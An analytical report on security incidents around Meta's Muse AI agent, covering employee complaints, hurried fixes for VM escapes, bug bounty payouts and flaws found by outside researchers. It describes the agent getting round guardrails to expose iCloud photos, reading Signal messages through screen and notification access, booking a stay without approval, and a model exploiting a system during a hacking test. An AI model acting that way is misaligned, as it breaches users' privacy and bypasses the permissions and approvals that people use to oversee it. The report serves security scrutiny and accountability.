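Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, posted that he kept having to log back in, sometimes several times within a few minutes. It's unclear whether he was losing access to Muse itself or to an account he had connected to it. Ending a session early is safer than leaving it open too long, because a thief can't use a closed session. But people who have to enter a password many times a day tend to stop checking who is asking for it, which makes a fake login page more likely to work.

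Other employees were happy with Muse. One had used it to arrange itineraries and ground transport on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia, and called it "the third participant". The trip was a hard test of usefulness, which Muse seems to have passed, but it wasn't much of a security test. Although a couple would notice if a driver didn't turn up, they might never learn if a booking site received a copy of their passport that it didn't need.

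### The iCloud photos

iCloud is Apple's online storage service, and it often holds an iPhone owner's whole photo library. According to Reuters, someone asked the agent to identify the toys visible in pictures from a child's birthday party. The agent then got around guardrails and exposed a person's personal iCloud photos.

Reuters doesn't mention an attacker or a hostile web page, and the request was harmless. If its account is complete, the agent caused the problem while working on the request, and there was no planted instruction for the injection classifiers to find.

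Several important facts are missing:

- whose photos they were, and how many
- who saw them
- whether the agent reached them through a connector, a browser or an app on someone's phone or computer
- which guardrail it got around
- whether Meta has fixed the problem

The seriousness of the case depends on which kind of guardrail the agent got past. It could have been an instruction telling the model not to open private albums, and models sometimes ignore such instructions. It could also have been a rule in Sentinel, which Sheasha describes as a check that "the agent can't override". If the agent got past Sentinel while looking for toys, that description is wrong, and an attacker could probably get past it too.

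There are at least four ways to read the incident, and Meta's protections would have worked differently in each.

**The agent opened more of the employee's photos than it had permission to.** For example, it might have searched the whole library when the employee meant it to look at one album. Perhaps no one else saw the photos, but they would still have gone to Meta's model servers. VM isolation wouldn't have prevented this, since a user's photos are allowed into that user's VM. Hiding credentials from the agent wouldn't have helped either, because it can use a login it can't see.

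An approval prompt could have stopped it, but only if Sentinel treated access to the rest of the library as a new request. If the employee had already allowed Muse to read iCloud photos, no new prompt would have been needed. A narrower permission would have been better. Axios reports that users can limit a permission to one task or period of time, so an employee could in principle allow only a single search of the party pictures.

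**The agent may have lacked permission to use iCloud and found another way to the photos.** This explanation best fits the phrase "routing around guardrails", and later tests make it more believable. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes how Reuters investigated an employee's complaint that Muse had read a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, and asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Apple laptop, Muse bypassed its connectors and used the computer's accessibility and screenshot tools, which it had received permission to use during setup. On an Android phone, it read the messages from notifications.

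An agent that can read a Signal chat from the screen can look at a photo library the same way. VM isolation doesn't prevent this because the photos are on the user's device, which Muse has permission to access, and hiding credentials doesn't help because the user is already logged in. An approval prompt would help only if Sentinel treated viewing the screen like a request through a connector.

The device's own settings may be a stronger barrier. Constantin (2026) notes in *An extreme privacy violation* that the same requests failed on an iPhone. Meta says that Mac and Android phone users have to grant these permissions themselves, and that a Mac asks for confirmation more than once. But an employee reported that Muse had access to Android notifications by default. Even users who clicked "allow" may have thought they were only letting Muse operate an app, not read everything on the screen.

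**The agent sent the photos to an outside service.** Someone trying to identify a toy might well upload a picture of it to an image search site, and an agent might do the same. If the upload described in the earlier version of the Reuters story is this incident, this explanation becomes the most likely one, perhaps combined with the agent having reached the photos in an unexpected way. The images would then be on another company's servers, and disconnecting iCloud wouldn't remove them.

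This is the case that Sentinel should handle best. VM isolation and hidden credentials don't stop a picture from leaving through a permitted internet connection, but taint tracking should trigger an approval prompt. Either Sentinel didn't show a prompt, or the employee approved one without understanding it, or the agent used a route that Sentinel didn't detect as an upload. One such route would be creating a public link to an album, because the request goes only to Apple and contains no pictures, but anyone with the link can then see them. Read-only access would prevent the agent from creating the link.

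The photos belonged to someone else. The harmless explanation is that a relative had shared an album of the party pictures with the employee, in which case the agent could have opened them legitimately. None of the three protections takes the relative's wishes into account.

A mix-up between two Muse accounts would be much worse, and it is the only explanation in which VM isolation is the main protection. One user's agent should not be able to access another's VM, but users share the model servers, and an error there could send one person's data to another. Hidden credentials wouldn't prevent such an error. An approval prompt wouldn't either, because the person who received the photos would not have asked their agent to send anything.

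The second reading, in which the agent used access meant for something else, seems the most likely. It matches Reuters' description, and outsiders have since seen Muse do something very similar. The problem is also hard to fix with better isolation, because Meta wants Muse to find its own way around obstacles, and permission to see the screen lets it get around almost any limit on a particular connector.

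### How common such failures are

A few posts can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many employees were testing Muse, how much they used it and how many problems they didn't post about. Reuters also naturally chose the interesting posts to describe.

Even a complete count would leave the true rate uncertain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 employees used Muse in launch week and exactly one had photos exposed. The standard 95% confidence interval for the weekly rate would run from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Among the 3 million people using Muse each week soon after the launch, that would mean between 8 and 1,700 cases a week, and Meta would find it hard to call the higher figure an isolated incident.

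The uncertainty is greater still because employees aren't typical users. They know more about computers, have a place to report problems, and may try stranger things than the public does. They can also report only what they notice. Somebody noticed the problem with the photos, but an upload to an image search site might leave no sign. None of the posts that Reuters described at launch concerned a VM escape, although Koebler reported that Meta's engineers were hurrying to fix flaws of that kind in the same weeks.

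More posts have since become public. By 18 November, Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen posts describing unwanted actions by Muse since its launch. Many came from a group that Meta set up for employees to flag problems, so the posts are little evidence of how often Muse works well. Meta called the examples Reuters asked about "isolated incidents".

These later posts also show that an employee can be wrong about what happened. One man was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts, at Capital One and Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that he was seeing another customer's data. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said that Meta had built in prompts that make the agent contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to be inventing things to talk about, often money or security. Ma, summarising the Reuters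 report, writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but Paul writes in the report itself that Reuters couldn't establish whether the data was real.

The iCloud post could contain the same kind of mistake. If the agent only told the employee that it had opened or uploaded private photos, it might have made that up, but that explanation wouldn't hold if the employee saw real family pictures.

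Constantin mentions an employee who reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta's design requires approval for purchases, so if the booking was real and the employee had given no standing permission, the approval step failed. Even a low failure rate would be a serious problem, because Meta has promised that this won't happen. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, so the user might also have to pay for the room.

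Testers showed that Muse could read Signal messages through notifications. That result is more informative than the number of employees who complained, because it means anyone with the same phone settings was exposed. Nobody outside Meta has reported a similar test of the iCloud case, which would be fairly easy to run with a spare Apple account and some harmless pictures.

Reuters published one set of figures on incidents inside Meta, which covers the whole company and doesn't separate out Muse. According to Paul, major technical and security incidents rose 40% from the previous year because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents, and the time employees spent dealing with them rose 70%. The average incident therefore took about a fifth more employee time.

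| Launch-week report | Type | Relevant protection | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCloud photos exposed | Security | Narrow permissions and an approval prompt, or VM isolation if the photos came from another Muse account | Whose photos, who saw them, by what route and past which guardrail |
| Sensitive information uploaded without permission | Security | Sentinel's check on outgoing data, with an approval prompt | What the agent uploaded and where, and whether this was the iCloud case |
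| Ticket watch stopped after about 15 minutes | Reliability | None of the security measures, though error messages would help | The cause, and which sites were involved |
| Bosworth's repeated logouts | Reliability | None | Which login failed, and why |
| Honeymoon travel arranged | Success | Not applicable | Which accounts Muse used, and how often it asked for approval |

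## The virtual-machine flaws fixed before launch and the decision to release

While employees were posting about ticket alerts and family photos, Meta's infrastructure teams were fixing flaws in the boundary between users' virtual machines (VMs) and the servers that ran them. Koebler made this public on 5 October, four weeks after the launch, in an account based on internal posts, security documents and an anonymous source at Meta.

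In the weeks before the launch, Meta's engineers found several security flaws, some in KVM, the Linux virtualisation software that runs Muse's VMs. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user escape from a VM and read sensitive internal databases. The problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg, and several security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it. Koebler does not report that anyone used the flaws against Meta.

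### The executives' post and the anonymous source

On 18 September, ten days after the launch, three executives wrote about the work to Meta's core infrastructure team: Surupa Biswas, vice-president of core infrastructure; Francois Richard, vice-president of engineering; and Josh Barry, a senior director of engineering. They described a "mad dash" by several teams, which they attributed to "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" and a heightened awareness of safety problems with agents. The work began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends".

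The post is good evidence that the rush happened, because the people in charge of the work signed it and had no reason to make things sound worse than they were. It is weaker evidence that the work went well, because managers thanking a team that has just worked through its weekends are unlikely to list what is still broken.

The harsher claims come from the anonymous source, who felt that managers wanted hot fixes (quick repairs outside the normal schedule) as fast as possible, without delaying the launch. The source called the result "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers thought a "massive data breach" caused by Hatch was inevitable. The parts of the executives' post that Koebler quotes neither support nor contradict these claims.

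The source may well be right about the mood in the security teams, but is giving one person's view of the fixes and a second-hand report of what colleagues believe. The claim about the databases has better support because Koebler attributes it to internal documents as well as the source. But that claim is about what an attacker could have reached, and Koebler doesn't mention a test in which someone reached it.

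The predicted breach has no date or size, so the prediction is almost impossible to refute. Later problems don't settle whether it was right. In October, researchers accessed 6,800 shared Muse conversations, some containing internal company documents, as Washenko reported in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (2026). They used the chat-sharing feature, not a VM escape, and 6,800 conversations is a small number for a service with 10 million users. The flaw that Reuters revealed in late September could have exposed a user's VM, but Reuters describes it as a risk, not a breach. The engineers' prediction would be more useful as a probability, such as the chance of losing 100,000 people's data within a year.

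A Meta spokesperson told Koebler that Muse was "the first personal AI agent built for everyone" and that the company was proud of its work to make it safe, secure and private. The spokesperson said Muse has built-in protections and controls that let people decide how they use it. The spokesperson ended by saying, as reported in Spanish in Europa Press' *Meta corrigió vulnerabilidades halladas en su agente Muse con parches urgentes* (2026), that Meta had strengthened Muse through extensive internal testing, simulated attacks and its bug bounty, and that this work was continuing. In the statement, the spokesperson didn't dispute the VM escapes or the database claim, or address whether the launch date limited the fixes.

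### A bad summer for KVM

The phrase "reported KVM escapes" leaves unclear who reported them. The reports could have come from Meta's own testers, outsiders in its bug bounty, or researchers publishing flaws that affected every company using KVM. All three probably contributed, but the published flaws are the easiest to check.

Koebler connects at least one of the flaws to a KVM weakness that became public in July, and links to a news story about a 16-year-old flaw. This matches Januscape, which researchers disclosed on 6 July. Underhill (2026) reports in *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* that the flaw had been in KVM for about 16 years before Linux developers fixed it in June. Arnold (2026) writes in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that it affected every release of Ubuntu. According to VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*,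 the public demonstration only crashed the server, but the researcher reported having a private version that took control of it.

A second escape, Zapscape, followed in early August. Fikar writes in *Zapscape* that the flaw dated from 2020 and could let an administrator inside a VM take over the whole server. VirtFusion, which sells software for running VMs, groups the two with a third, ITScape, as "The KVM Escape Trilogy". Meta's spike therefore came in a summer when every cloud company using KVM had urgent repairs to make.

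That makes the existence of the flaws a poor reason to blame Meta. The timing is harder to excuse. The Januscape fix entered the main version of Linux on 16 June, ten weeks before Meta's push began. Koebler writes only that Meta's flaw "was related to" the July one, which leaves at least three possibilities:

- Meta hadn't yet installed the fix on the servers that would run Muse. This would be a failure of routine maintenance.
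- Meta had installed it, but someone found a way around it or a similar flaw nearby. Here Meta would have done better than most companies.
- The July flaw led Meta's engineers to search their own additions to the virtualisation software, where they found a related mistake. This is what a good security team should do after such news.

Installing a fix also takes longer than downloading it. VirtFusion tells its customers to restart each affected server after patching it, so they must first stop the server's VMs or move them elsewhere. Restarts would have disrupted few Muse VMs before launch, but Meta now has millions of users whose agents are supposed to work through the night.

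How quickly Meta can patch its servers after a KVM escape is published matters more for users today than the flaws it fixed in September. If, to use invented numbers, researchers published three escapes a year and Meta took ten days to patch all its servers after each one, then for 30 days a year anyone with a free Muse account could try a publicly known attack on a server holding other people's credentials. If Meta took two days, that would fall to six days a year. Meta could publish its usual patching time without helping attackers much.

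The executives' second reason, greater awareness of safety problems with agents, may refer partly to an incident involving one of Meta's own models. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during a test of its hacking skills. Meta's testing partner, Irregular, had failed to block internet access, and the model found and exploited a vulnerability. In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that the incident raised "fundamental questions" about Meta's safeguards, including its sandboxing and containment.

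The route to the internet was open, so the incident did not involve an escape from a VM. But it changed who might attempt one. A malicious user no longer needs to be an expert if the agent can do the technical work, and an agent that pursues a task too persistently might try to get past a barrier without being asked. Muse launched with a later version of the same model.

### The new network limits

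The executives say the teams took steps to "reduce the surface area accessible to Hatch agents", leaving programs in the VM fewer services and features to attack. They say the teams also restricted the "port/IP destinations" that Muse and its host servers can reach. An IP address identifies a machine on a network, and a port number identifies a service on that machine.

Both changes differ from repairing a flaw, which closes one known way out of the VM. Removing a feature also closes any unknown ways out through it. Januscape, for example, affects nested virtualisation, in which one VM runs another inside it. Few users would need this for tasks such as booking a flight, so if Muse's VMs had the feature, Meta could switch it off with little effect on users.

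The network limits are designed on the assumption that an attacker will escape the virtual machine anyway. They matter a great deal on a network as flat as Meta's. If a server needs to contact only Meta's model servers, its update service and the internet, a rule can allow those connections and block all others. An attacker who escapes onto the server then cannot connect to an internal database, even with a valid password for it.

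How well such a limit works depends on where Meta enforces it. Rules on the server itself are quicker to install, but they fail once an attacker controls its kernel, which the most serious KVM escapes make possible. Rules in separate network equipment, or on the database's own machine, would still hold. Koebler's quotations from the post don't include which kind Meta used. Knowing this would be one way to test the source's description of the protections as half-baked.

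A restriction added in a hurry can also be incomplete. Muse has to reach almost any public internet address, and engineers must find every internal service it needs before blocking the rest. If they miss one, Muse stops working for some users, so it is tempting shortly before a launch to leave a broad range of addresses open and tighten it later.

### How Meta got to the release

Sheasha lists three kinds of testing before launch, and each is good at finding different problems.

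The first was use by Meta's own staff, which began in early 2026. Employees using their own email and photos are good at finding mistakes that testers wouldn't think of. They are unlikely to discover a VM escape, because ordinary use doesn't involve attacking the server's kernel.

The second was "agentic red teaming". A red team tries to break a system before real attackers do. Sheasha doesn't define the phrase, which could mean people attacking an agent, agents doing the attacking, or both. He also doesn't say how many attacks were tried, how many succeeded or how many flaws remained.

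Meta also ran a private bug bounty, open only to invited researchers. This lets people who don't share the designers' assumptions test the system without opening it to the public. Its value depends on how many people took part, for how long, and whether they could attack the servers or only the agent. Meta opened the programme to everyone on launch day.

According to Paul, Vishal Shah said that Meta had already delayed Muse's release "in April" to improve security. The wording could mean that April was the planned release date or that Meta decided in April to delay it. Either way, Meta spent more than four months on further work, which Shah said allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" and meet Meta's minimum requirements for product safety, security, privacy, model performance and other measures.

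Meta doesn't appear to have published those requirements. Its launch announcement and Sheasha's post describe Muse's protections in detail, including the container and the Sentinel, but neither includes a standard for release, such as how many attacks those protections had to stop.

Whether a minimum security requirement can delay a launch may depend on its exact wording. Meta could give that name to the rule "No server that runs Muse has a known, unpatched VM escape", which would have stopped a launch on 8 September if one server was still waiting for its fix. It could also give it to "Every known VM escape has an owner and a plan", which would have allowed the launch.

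Shah's list also mixes security with model performance. If Meta combined the areas into one overall judgement, rather than requiring Muse to pass in each separately, a strong model could make up for a weak VM.

Paul writes that "Meta determined" that the work was sufficient. Neither Shah nor Sheasha names an outside organisation that could have blocked the release, or a security executive who could have overruled the product's managers. This is normal for consumer software, and Meta's engineers know the system much better than an outsider could. But Meta wanted to launch Muse, and it also set the requirements, assessed the results and published neither.

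It is also unclear when Meta made this judgement. If it was before 27 August, the spike in reported escapes was new evidence against it, and Meta should have reconsidered. If Meta decided in the last days before launch, it was judging fixes that were at most 12 days old. On launch day, Meta told customers that each Muse was "contained so no one else's agent can reach it". For the known escapes, that was true only if the hurried repairs had reached every server that ran Muse.

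### What Meta pays for flaws

Meta's bug bounty gives a rough idea of which failures worry the company most. It pays up to $300,000 for a VM escape from Muse that reaches Meta's production services or internal networks, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

These amounts are maximums. Meta's *Payout guidelines* explain that staff who assess reports reduce the amount for mitigating factors, at their sole discretion. An injection that works only if the user approves three strange prompts would presumably earn much less than one that needs no approval. Meta also says that it pays for the maximum security impact its own staff find, so a researcher who reports a small flaw can earn more if Meta's engineers discover that it leads to a more serious one.

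Both amounts are in line with Meta's existing bounties. Before Muse was released, Meta's guidelines already offered up to $300,000 for a VM escape, in a list about trusted execution environments, the sealed-off hardware that WhatsApp's AI summaries use. The $130,000 for an injection equals the top payment for an account takeover on Meta's other services. Other companies pay similar amounts for escapes. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), and Microsoft offers up to $250,000 for an escape from its Hyper-V virtualisation system.

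| Flaw | Payment |
|---|---|
| VM escape from Muse into Meta's production services | Up to $300,000 |
| Running an attacker's code on a phone through one of Meta's apps | Up to $300,000 |
| VM escape from Microsoft's Hyper-V | Up to $250,000 |
| Januscape, paid by Google | $250,000 |
| Prompt injection affecting one Muse user | Up to $130,000 |
| Takeover of an account on Meta's other services | Up to $130,000 |
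| Bypassing two-factor login on Meta's other services | Up to $20,000 |

Meta clearly ranks an attack on its own systems and many users above an attack on one person. That order is reasonable, but the payments differ much less than the harm does. If 100 users share a server, an attacker who takes over its kernel could read all their data, which would be worth $13 million at $130,000 a person. The price of a VM escape reflects how rare and difficult it is and what other buyers would pay, as well as the damage it could do.

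The ranking also leaves out probability. Meta's own tests suggest that a patient attacker can find a working prompt injection far more easily than a VM escape. An injection, for which Meta pays $130,000, is therefore more likely to harm an individual user than a VM escape, for which it pays $300,000. By paying as much for an injection as for an account takeover, Meta at least recognises that someone who controls a person's agent may not need the person's password. The payment for an injection may even be too low, since one Muse can have access to a dozen accounts.

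Under the bounty's terms, Meta promises not to sue researchers for accidental or good-faith violations, and it waives any of its other terms that conflict with permitted research. But Muse acts on other companies' services, and Meta can't waive their rules. If a researcher tests an injection through an airline's website and the airline sues, Meta promises only to make it known that its programme authorised the work. This could discourage researchers from testing the tasks people use Muse for.

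### The case that the process worked

Meta's best defence begins with its engineers finding the flaws before the public had access to Muse, which is the purpose of testing. At that stage, the people who could reach the vulnerable servers through Muse were mostly employees and invited researchers, whereas a month later an attacker could have signed up for a free account.

The flaws were also hard to find. Januscape remained for 16 years in code that Google, Amazon and others depended on. No company could launch a product built on KVM if it had to wait until KVM had no undiscovered flaws. A reasonable standard is to repair the known flaws, limit the damage from unknown ones and prepare to respond when the next one is found. The changes the executives described meet the first two parts of this standard.

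The escalation also worked, because the engineers' concerns reached the chief executive and several teams dropped other work to address them. Meta had already delayed Muse over security, so the claim that nothing could have stopped the launch needs evidence. Even Koebler writes that a security push like this is "not necessarily unusual" before a major product launch.

A deadline can also improve security. Large companies often put off tightening network rules for years because the work is tedious and might break something. Meta's teams had a reason to finish this work because millions of strangers would soon be able to run code in the company's data centres.

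### The case that the launch date drove the fixes

On this view, Meta fitted the security work around a fixed launch date. On 24 August, The Information reported on internal documents that called for a launch within weeks. The hardening push began three days later, and Meta launched 12 days after that. There is no sign that the new escapes delayed the launch, though a spike in the most serious class of flaw Meta recognises would normally be a good reason to wait.

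The executives' own words support this better than the anonymous source does. They described a "handful of weeks" of work, but Muse launched only 12 days after the push began, which few people would call a handful of weeks. Just over three weeks had passed by 18 September, when they wrote the post, so the work probably continued after the public had started using Muse. The urgent repairs may have come first, and the later work may only have added extra protection, but Meta still released Muse before its infrastructure teams had finished the hardening they considered necessary.

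Limits on where a VM's server can connect should be part of the first design of a system that runs strangers' code, especially on a flat network. Meta's engineers had described that network, and a tool for restricting programs on it, at a public conference nine months earlier. If the limits were still missing or too loose in late August, either Meta hadn't used the April delay to work on this problem or four months hadn't been enough to fix it.

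Fixing a kernel flaw quickly is risky because the change can introduce a new flaw or leave part of the old one in place, and retesting takes time. Under a deadline, engineers tend to block the known attack rather than remove the underlying weakness.

Meta also had commercial reasons not to wait. In the week before the launch, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major model announcements, and Axios described Meta as trying to keep pace. Alexandr Wang said in the same article that Zuckerberg had talked to investors about personal agents. Muse was central to Zuckerberg's plans, and it was already late. Meta might have wanted to keep the launch date for these reasons, but they aren't evidence of what anyone decided.

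### Which facts would decide it

The two cases are partly compatible, since people rushing to meet a launch date can still do good work. The public evidence suggests that Meta took the known escapes seriously and fixed at least the worst of them before launch, but that it launched before completing the wider hardening. The conclusion about the hardening depends heavily on what the executives meant by a "handful of weeks", which Meta could easily clarify.

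Other answers would carry more weight than another statement of pride in the product:

| Question | Answer that would favour the process | Answer that would favour the date |
|---|---|---|
| Had Meta repaired every known escape on all Muse servers by 8 September? | Yes, and a separate team had retested the repairs | Some servers or flaws were still waiting |
| What work remained after the launch? | Extra layers of protection | Limits that the original design relied on |
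| When did Meta first have the Januscape fix on these servers? | In June or July | During the push |
| Did anyone propose a delay in late August? | Yes, and security staff had the authority to impose one | Yes, and product managers refused, or nobody felt able to ask |
| When did Meta decide that Muse met its requirements? | After it had tested the repairs | Before 27 August, with no second review |
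| Did anyone check old server logs for escapes? | Yes, and they found none | No, or the logs no longer existed |

Meta could answer most of these questions without giving details about the flaws that would help an attacker. After a serious incident, companies often publish when they found and fixed each problem and the reason for any delay between the two.

The most revealing of these questions is whether the security teams had the power to postpone the launch. If they did and chose not to use it, the rush reflects their judgement that 12 days was enough. If they didn't, Meta's minimum requirements were only advice. The anonymous source's account suggests that the teams lacked this power, but Meta did delay Muse once before. Minutes of the meeting at which Meta approved the release would probably answer the question, but nobody has published them.

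## What outside researchers found after launch

By late November 2026, four problems that outsiders had found in Muse were public: a flaw in the Mac app, a way into a user's VM, shared chats that strangers could find, and an attack on a user's VM through a malicious web page. The second became public only because a reporter saw an internal Meta document, so outsiders may well have reported other flaws that Meta has never disclosed.

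### The Mac app

Meta released a Mac version of Muse on 17 September. With the user's permission, it can read local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar, and it keeps running after the user closes its window. Four days later Patrick Wardle, a former employee of the US National Security Agency who founded the Objective-See Foundation, published a working demonstration of malware taking over the app.

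The attacker needed a program already running on the Mac under the user's account, but that program needed no special permissions. Wardle said a remote attacker could get one running through ClickFix, a trick that fools the user into running a single command, according to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026).

Wardle showed that the attacker could then read what the user dictated to Muse, add instructions that Muse trusted, and capture the token used to sign in to the user's Muse account. The token gave access to past chats and to Muse on the user's other devices. Wardle used it to make the app on his own iPhone report its exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send.

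Malware on a Mac can already do harm, but macOS normally stops one app from reading another's files and saved logins or using the microphone without permission. A user may have granted Muse many of those permissions, and an attacker who controls Muse can use them all. Wardle also warned that security software may not detect the attack, because the commands come from a legitimate app. He advised people not to install Muse.

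Someone who has the token for Muse itself can tell Muse to open the mailbox, so the VM, the separate credential store and Sentinel are of limited use against them. The attack didn't break into Meta's cloud, and Columbus writes that it did not defeat any of those three protections.

Approval prompts might still have helped. In Wardle's tests, Muse drafted messages but didn't send them, which may have been because Sentinel required approval or because the model was cautious. It matters more whether the stolen token also lets a thief answer approval prompts, since those appear in the Muse app. If it does, the thief can both direct the agent and approve its actions.

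Meta fixed the app within a day by removing an undocumented setting from the public version. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs called the flaw a local privilege escalation, in which a program already on a computer gains more access than it should have, and said it was not a remote exploit. Wardle confirmed the patch but repeated the point about ClickFix. Both were right, since the flaw couldn't let anyone into a Mac by itself, but people do fall for requests to paste in a command.

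Removing the setting stops new thefts but doesn't cancel tokens already stolen, so Meta would also have had to end the affected sessions. Few people could have been exposed, though, because the app had been out for only four days.

Wardle did not warn Meta before publishing. He told The Hacker News that he wanted users to understand the risk, and that full disclosure is often the fastest way to get such a flaw fixed. Meta's quick repair supports his second point. But until the fix arrived, attackers had working code while users had no update to install.

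### What employers can't see

Columbus used the incident to raise a separate problem for companies. An employee can install Muse without asking anyone and connect it to a work mailbox or sales database, giving Muse whatever access the employee has.

The employee can see Muse's audit trail, but Columbus found no equivalent for the employer. Meta's launch documents describe no administrator console, no way to export records to a company's security-monitoring system and no link to software that prevents data leaks. Columbus found none of these in the product either. Meta had not replied to his questions when he published.

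When Wardle's demonstration appeared, a company's security team would have wanted to know which employees had the Mac app and which work accounts they had connected to it. The team could have used software that lists installed programs to find the app on company laptops. To identify the connected accounts, it would probably have had to ask each employee or check the connected services one by one.

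Many companies look for risky connections by listing the OAuth permissions their employees have granted. This list won't show a connection if the employee gave Muse an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a service directly, because doing so creates no OAuth permission. Columbus recommends checking the records of who created API keys and the service's audit log.

Columbus also tested what an employee without programming skills could do. Seven plain-language requests produced a working app for tracking business deals. In a separate test, Muse added a row of data to a live Google Sheet in nine seconds. That test involved no leak, and because Columbus used a personal Google account, it doesn't show whether a company's controls would have detected or blocked the change.

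Employees were using unapproved AI tools with company data before Muse existed. In a 2026 survey by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, 65% of organisations said they had found employees doing this with sensitive data, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026). Muse may make such use harder to control because it stores its memory and files in a VM that belongs to the employee. If the employee resigns, the company can close the work mailbox, but copies of its contents may remain in the former employee's Muse.

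These findings concern missing features, but Meta sells Muse to individuals, and personal email apps don't usually give employers a list of their users' accounts either. An employer that doesn't want Muse connected to its data can block the app and restrict API keys, but it has to do so in advance.

### A way into a user's virtual machine

On 25 September The Information reported that an outside researcher had used Meta's bug bounty to report a flaw that could let an attacker into a user's VM. The story drew on an internal Meta incident report. A Reuters summary, published in The Express Tribune as *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), doesn't name the researcher or explain what an attacker would have needed to exploit the flaw.

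Meta grades incidents on a five-level scale, with lower numbers for more serious incidents. It first rated this one SEV-2, the third-highest level, which it typically uses for incidents with a significant impact. Meta reportedly lowered the rating to SEV-3 later. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) cites an earlier report by The Information that an agent similar to OpenClaw had caused a SEV-1 incident at Meta, one level more serious than this incident's first rating.

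The downgrade is hard to interpret. Meta may have found that the attack was harder than it first appeared. It may instead have found that nobody had used the flaw, or that an early repair had removed most of the danger. In either of those cases, the flaw could still have been severe when the researcher found it. Companies can also be too lenient in rating their own incidents, though the first rating suggests that Meta's staff took this one seriously.

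Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning inside Muse. A warning can only help if the user's behaviour affects the outcome, so the flaw probably depended on something the user did, such as giving Muse a stranger's file or approving an unusual request. An attacker who breaks out of one VM and into another needs nothing from the victim. If the flaw did depend on the user, the main protections involved would be the approval prompt and the model's resistance to planted instructions.

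However, Meta may have repaired the flaw quietly and added the warning as a general precaution. The Reuters summary doesn't mention a repair, and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

If the warning was the main remedy, it was a weak one, because people who approve most prompts without much thought are unlikely to remember a notice they read once. A warning can still help people decide whether to connect a sensitive account, but Muse had about 2.8 million downloads by late September, and many of those users had presumably already decided.

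### The shared chats

Muse let users share a conversation by creating a link that anyone could open without logging in. On 18 October the security company Claroc published research showing that it had found more than 6,800 of these links without being sent any of them.

That figure counts links, and Claroc opened only a few hundred of them. Most of the pages it opened were unremarkable, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). The exceptions included:

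- a marketing company's revenue review, marked for its chief executive
- a small-business owner's loan application
- a property investor's report with addresses, mortgages and income
- a year of holiday dates for dozens of employees at one workplace
- a job candidate's notes for a confidential call with an AI company, including the name of a contact there and the time of the meeting

An attacker could use several of these without breaking into anything else. For example, a fraudster could check the holiday calendar for a week when a manager is away, then email the accounts department in that manager's name.

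Human Resources Director says that Claroc described six sensitive pages. If Claroc had opened 300 pages at random, an invented number, and found only those six, the same proportion of 6,800 pages would be about 136. The true number could be higher if the six are only examples, or lower if the researchers, who could see the titles, opened the most promising pages first.

#### Choice, default or flaw

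The users chose to share these conversations, and a flaw in Muse's links let strangers find them. Muse did not make chats public by default.

Many services share documents through an address containing a random code that is too long to guess, and the page is private only while the code stays secret. Muse's codes were long enough, but Meta put them in the site's name, along with the chat's title. Before a browser opens a page, the computer looks up the site's name but not the rest of the address. Some companies collect records of these lookups and let customers search them, so the records could include everything needed to open a Muse chat's page.

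Meta's help page said that anyone with the link could see a shared chat. A careful reader could have inferred that a friend might forward the link, but not that opening it might also add it to a searchable commercial database, so it would be unfair to blame users for most of the exposure.

The links never expired, which made the problem worse. A loan application that someone shared with an adviser for one afternoon in September was still available in October. If the links had expired after a week or two, most of the old pages would have closed before Claroc found them. Meta had told search engines not to list the shared pages, but that instruction doesn't prevent anyone from opening them.

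Claroc didn't contact the users, so it couldn't confirm what they intended. Some may have wanted a wide audience, but it's hard to believe that the job candidate wanted the public to read notes for a confidential call.

Only the secrecy of the link's address protected what the user published. VM isolation doesn't apply to something the user has decided to publish. Sentinel could have asked for approval before Muse created the link, but the user would have said yes.

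#### Meta's response

Claroc reported the problem through the bug bounty on 8 October, and Meta had paused sharing by 20 October. Tracy Clayton, a spokesperson for Muse, told The Verge that Meta would "consider changes to how these links can be discovered" while it reviewed the report. That is close to an admission that the links' design was at fault.

Meta took up to 12 days to pause sharing, compared with one day to fix the Mac app flaw Wardle found. Publicity may explain the difference, but so may the work involved. Meta could fix the Mac app by removing one setting, whereas pausing sharing took away a feature many people were using.

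Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) reports that 40 shared pages tested after the pause no longer opened. Their addresses stayed in lookup records held by other companies, so the titles in those addresses are still readable. A title alone can reveal a secret, as in the invented example "Severance offer for Priya".

Claroc found no evidence that anyone had misused the pages, but it couldn't tell whether someone else had found them first. If Meta kept logs of visits to shared pages, it could look for any visitor who opened hundreds of unrelated chats, and then warn the people affected.

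### NebuSec's demonstration

The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 20 November the security company NebuSec published a demonstration of an attack using a malicious web page. The page let an attacker steal and alter a user's private chats and memories and, with further steps, take full control of the user's VM.

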